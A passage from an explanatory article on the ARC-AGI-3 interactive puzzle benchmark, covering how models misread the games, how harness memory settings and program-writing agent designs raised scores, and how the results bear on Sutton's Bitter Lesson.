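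AlexNot gets through all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, which leaves nearly all of the 12 hours for another system. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, 7.5 points above NVARC's 2025 private score. The two scores come from different hidden sets, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain suggests that the hand-written concepts solved some puzzles that a trained network missed. By December 2026, though, the best entries scored nearly three times as high.

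## ARC-AGI-3: what memory and software around the model change

In an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver has all the evidence before it starts. In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, the solver plays small turn-based games without being told the rules or the goal, and it has to work out both from what happens when it acts.

According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives only a 64 by 64 grid of cells (each with one of 16 colour codes), a list of the actions it can take, and the level it has reached at each step. The grid doesn't mark which cells form an object.

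According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, human testers received the same prompt and the same list of actions as the models. ARC Prize removed or revised games that proved too hard, and at least two people beat each of the remaining games.

The score, called relative human action efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. An agent scores 100% if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. Pressing a button just to see what it does counts as an action, so exploring lowers the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% against this baseline.

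ARC Prize made 135 games by hand. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, which are easier and serve as a demonstration. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 semi-private games, and ARC Prize keeps other games fully private.

### How two models misread the games

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To find out why, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their runs on the public games. The analysts wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so the analysts ran it in a special mode that asked for more explanation. It may have behaved somewhat differently there than in the scored runs.

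The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. By step 4, Opus had identified the action that turns the container, and by step 6 the one that dips it. It never combined the two actions, and it scored 0%.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. In ls20, the player has to work with combinations of keys, but GPT-5.5 treated it as Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks. Because the layouts were similar, the model assumed the whole game worked like Breakout and spent its actions testing moves that made no sense in ls20. Surface resemblance similarly guided people's recall in the experiment with Karla the hawk.

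Winning a level could also strengthen a wrong idea. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions with the wrong idea that a click teleported its character, which happened to work on that level. The next level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them. Like the extra test grids in *ConceptARC at Scale*, a second level exposes a rule that fitted the first by luck.

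Opus and GPT-5.5 also differed in a way their scores didn't show. Opus quickly settled on a theory and acted on it, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, often including the right one, but did not commit to any. In ar25, where objects move as mirror images, it identified the mirror effect and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This may be a failure of abstraction, but forgetting could also explain it, because the test software erased much of what the model had thought, and a player who can't remember why it rejected an idea would keep coming back to it.

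### From under 1% to 100%

The best score at launch was 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced 1.5% for a later Claude model, at a cost of more than $10,000. Scores then rose within a few months. The table shows results on the semi-private games. Between steps, the standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes, while the provider adapter also keeps its reasoning.

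| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5's score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both of GPT-6 Astra's come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For the last three models, ARC Prize's results page has one score each, including 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Fable 5.2. The page doesn't include the harness used, but its scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores that Faisal reports, so Fable 5.2's is probably an adapter score too. The standard-harness scores of 49.8%, 70.3% and 81.2% come only from Faisal's news report.

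The ranking of the top models depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news stories, including TNW's own, had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

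### What the two harnesses keep

OpenAI's researchers investigated the standard harness in July because GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes attached to them, but the harness discarded its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time without the plans and insights behind its earlier moves. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. A grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 grids. Opus 4.7 needed nearly that many actions for the first level of ka59 alone.

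OpenAI changed two settings. Retained reasoning lets the model use its earlier private reasoning at later steps, and compaction summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Together they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was more capable than its score suggested, but ARC Prize later found an even larger gap when it ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games.

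The Decoder reports ARC Prize's reply to OpenAI, which was that official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that models can be compared fairly. By September, ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of score. For GPT-6 Astra, it also varied how much the model reasoned before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
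|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

On the standard harness, more reasoning raised the score a great deal and lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer actions. With the adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

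That result complicates the explanation, because a model that does no private reasoning has little reasoning to retain. Much of the gain at that setting may instead come from compaction, or from continuing one conversation. OpenAI's figures don't separate the effects of retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI also says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so the standard harness may lower scores partly because it differs from their training conditions, as well as by making them forget. One could test the two explanations by training a model to play from its own notes alone and seeing how much of the gap remained.

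### Rules written as programs

Other groups built harnesses that also give the model a procedure to follow. In Schema, by Zeng and colleagues, the model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes the objects. The harness checks these predictions against the record of play, and the model revises the program when they are wrong. Once the program is good enough, the model can test moves in it without using up real actions, much as a Soar agent tries a pour on an imagined copy of the jugs.

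In ka59, a program based on Opus's theory would predict that a click moves the character. If a click on the second level did something else, the predicted grid would differ from the real one, and the model would have a specific error to explain. But the check only covers recorded moves, so a wrong theory that predicted every grid of the first level would pass until the second.

Schema scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the developers' own results on the 25 public games. When a game scored below 80, the developers reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score, which an agent in an official test can't do.

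Because several groups used GPT-5.6 Sol on the same public games, the effect of the harness is easy to see:

| Harness around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on public games |
|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| NOOA | 85.1% |
| Schema | 95.35% |
| Rodionov's version with exact checks | about 99% |

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes NOOA, an NVIDIA harness that instructs the model to store a program that models the game and reduces each grid to the few values that matter, to compare its predictions with what happens, and to carry lessons from level to level. The groups used different time limits and amounts of computation, so the smaller differences between harnesses in the table mean little.

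None of these comparisons shows which part of a harness is responsible for its effect. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) addressed this by testing four versions of one agent. The first had to keep a theory of the game in words. The second also had to write the theory as a program. The third was also prompted to simplify the program by replacing special cases with shared rules, the same preference that AlexNot builds into its search. The fourth also had to reproduce every recorded grid exactly. All four could write and run code and kept their files throughout a game, so they had the same tools but different requirements.

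The version with exact checks always came first with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each tested at two levels of effort. Its lead was sometimes narrow, and it used far more resources. Requiring the model to write a program did not reliably help on its own. With GPT-5.5, the version that kept its theory in words did better at both levels of effort than the one that only had to write a program. A better model or more effort often mattered more than the choice of version. Rodionov ran each combination only once per game, so small differences could be chance.

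The results changed with GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum effort, the version with a theory in words finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The version with exact checks still scored higher, and it also finished every level at a lower effort setting. But the games were public before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, and Rodionov had no hidden games to test on. He concludes only that agents have nearly exhausted the public set.

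Several other harnesses have scored at or near 100%. On the public games, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists 100.0% for Tycho, by Jens Lehmann and colleagues, and 99.9% for Retrodict, which makes the model show that a rule explains the recorded history before acting on it. Tycho cost $2,986 to run and Retrodict $654. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent toolkit, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with the same minimal harness that developers use in ordinary products.

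### Files of confirmed and rejected rules

For openly available models, the strongest evidence on hidden games comes from the ARC Prize contest. Frieder used the same compressed open model for ARC-AGI-3 as for ARC-AGI-2, running it on one graphics card for nine hours. Each agent tests its ideas about a game with a few actions at a time. It records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which it can still read when the conversation becomes too long and a new one starts.

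The file of rejected ideas addresses GPT-5.5's tendency to return to Tetris and Pong. Metacat's record of past snags served the same purpose, because Copycat, which had no such record, kept hitting the dead end at z.

Frieder's system scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard, and Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Frieder does not train the model on the test games, so everything the model learns about a game is in its conversation and files. After six hours, one of the two final entries switches the model to weights that Frieder had trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. How much of the score comes from the files is unknown.

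### The shorthand Astra invented

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models without a harness prompt to do so. It expressed the mechanics as logical rules and invented shorthand to track the situation and plan its moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

For cd82, such a shorthand might have one line for action 3, which turns the container, one for action 5, which dips it, and one for the goal, "paint = pattern, top left". (This is an illustration, not Astra's own text.) These few dozen characters would describe a situation that takes 4,096 cells to show in full. The model can copy the shorthand from note to note, change one symbol per move and check a ten-move plan without redrawing ten grids. Compact notes are especially useful on the standard harness, where notes are nearly all that survives from one step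 to the next.

The shorthand also bears on the dispute over the Structure-Mapping Engine. Its critics objected that a person had chosen the objects and relations before the program started. In ARC-AGI-3, nobody tells Astra what the objects are, so it has to find a description that suits the game. But nobody outside OpenAI can check how much practice with similar games Astra had in training. If it had a lot, some of the abstracting happened then.

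### Old memories in new software

Sumers, Yao and colleagues drew the link between language-model agents and the older research programme in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023). They compare language models with production systems. A model turns a piece of text into a likely continuation much as a production rule turns the contents of working memory into new contents, except that the model has no explicit list of rules. They argue that an agent needs the parts that architectures such as Soar put around their rules, and they sort an agent's memories into four kinds that Soar also has. Applied to ARC-AGI-3, their scheme looks like this:

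| Memory | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Schema | Frieder's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working (in use now) | Recent grids and notes | Recent grids and earlier reasoning | Current situation as objects and values | Current conversation |
| Episodic (what happened) | Past moves, oldest deleted | Conversation, older parts summarized | Record of play, used to test rules | What remains in the conversation |
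| Semantic (what is true) | Notes the model wrote | Facts kept in the summary | Rules of the game | Files of confirmed and rejected rules |
| Procedural (how to act) | The model's trained network | The model's trained network | The network and the program it wrote | The network and reusable scripts |

The parts match well but work differently. In ACT-R's memory, a fact the player uses on every move stays available. The standard harness deletes messages by age alone, so a discovery from the first level disappears unless the model keeps copying it into its notes. Compaction is closer to ACT-R in its effect, since useful facts tend to survive. But what survives depends on the summary the model writes, and no equation predicts what it will leave out.

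People wrote TacAir-Soar's rules, whereas Schema and Frieder's system start each game with no rules for it, and the model writes them during play. This is closer to Soar's chunking, except that chunking only restates what the agent could already work out. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to guess rules that don't follow from what it already knows, so it needs a test that can reject wrong guesses, and replaying the record provides one.

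Sumers and colleagues warned that letting an agent write its own procedures is riskier than letting it store facts, because the agent can introduce bugs. Rodionov's results fit this warning. Writing a program without exact checks helped little, perhaps because errors in the program can carry over into every plan made with it.

### Testing the Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a system. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and general methods that can use ever more computation overtake the system. His main examples are chess and Go, where large-scale search and learning beat programs full of human knowledge, and speech recognition and computer vision, where statistical learning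 replaced hand-designed features. Sutton identified search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. He concluded that researchers should build systems that can discover things for themselves instead of building in what people have already discovered.

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test because builders put such different things into their harnesses, including, in some cases, knowledge of particular games. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Sutton's argument fits this case best, because the builders had done the abstracting, as Evans did for ANALOGY, and none of it transferred. ARC Prize says it keeps custom harnesses out of its official scores for the same reason. It wants to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the people who built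 a system for the task.

The first winners of the contest's interim prizes in June had similar experiences with more general aids. Tufa Labs, which came first, gave a small open model little more than a way to write and run Python. According to ARC Prize, the team found that tools it had designed by hand made the model worse. The third-placed entry had code for proposing and comparing several actions, but its best run had all of it turned off. The second-placed entry did use built-in knowledge of how such games usually look, in the form of a preference for clicking on small shapes in rare colours that look like buttons.

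Schema, NOOA and Rodionov's strictest version carry no knowledge of any game, but they do contain a method, which is to guess the rules, write them as a program, test it and use it to plan. The method assumes that the world follows fixed rules that a short program can capture, which is true of these games but less true of a negotiation. In July, the method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by more than 80 points. By September, GPT-6 Astra was building symbolic models without being told to, and it reached 99.9% on hidden games with only its reasoning and a summary carried forward. This is the sequence Sutton describes, in which a built-in method gives an early advantage and a more capable model then catches up without it.

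However, the method itself is not a clear case of what Sutton warned against, because trying out moves inside a program is search, and revising the program when it fails is a kind of learning. Schema gives the model a way to spend more computation on a problem, which Sutton would approve of. Stronger models have made only the instruction to work this way less necessary, and Rodionov's exact checks still improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score and let it succeed with less effort.

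Stronger models still gain from retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no knowledge of the games and no method for solving them. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher with the adapter than with the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points higher. The difference for Claude Fable 5.2 was about 16 points, if its listed score does come from the adapter. Better models seem to lose less when the harness discards their reasoning, perhaps because they write better notes, but none has closed the gap. Nothing in Sutton's argument suggests that they should, since a model that has to work out the same game again at every step wastes the computation that his general methods depend on.

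More elaborate memory may not be needed either. Faisal reports that the contest's best-paper prize went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, who give the model a complete record of what it has seen and done and let it search that record with code. The builder only has to keep everything and can leave the model to decide what to look for.

The harness still makes a great difference for weaker models. On ARC Prize's list, the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%. Frieder's open model, with its files and months of engineering, reached 75.56 in the contest. The models, games and rules differ too much to credit the whole gap to the harness. No contest entry has claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3, and entrants who can't use the strongest models have little choice but to keep improving the software around the ones they can use.
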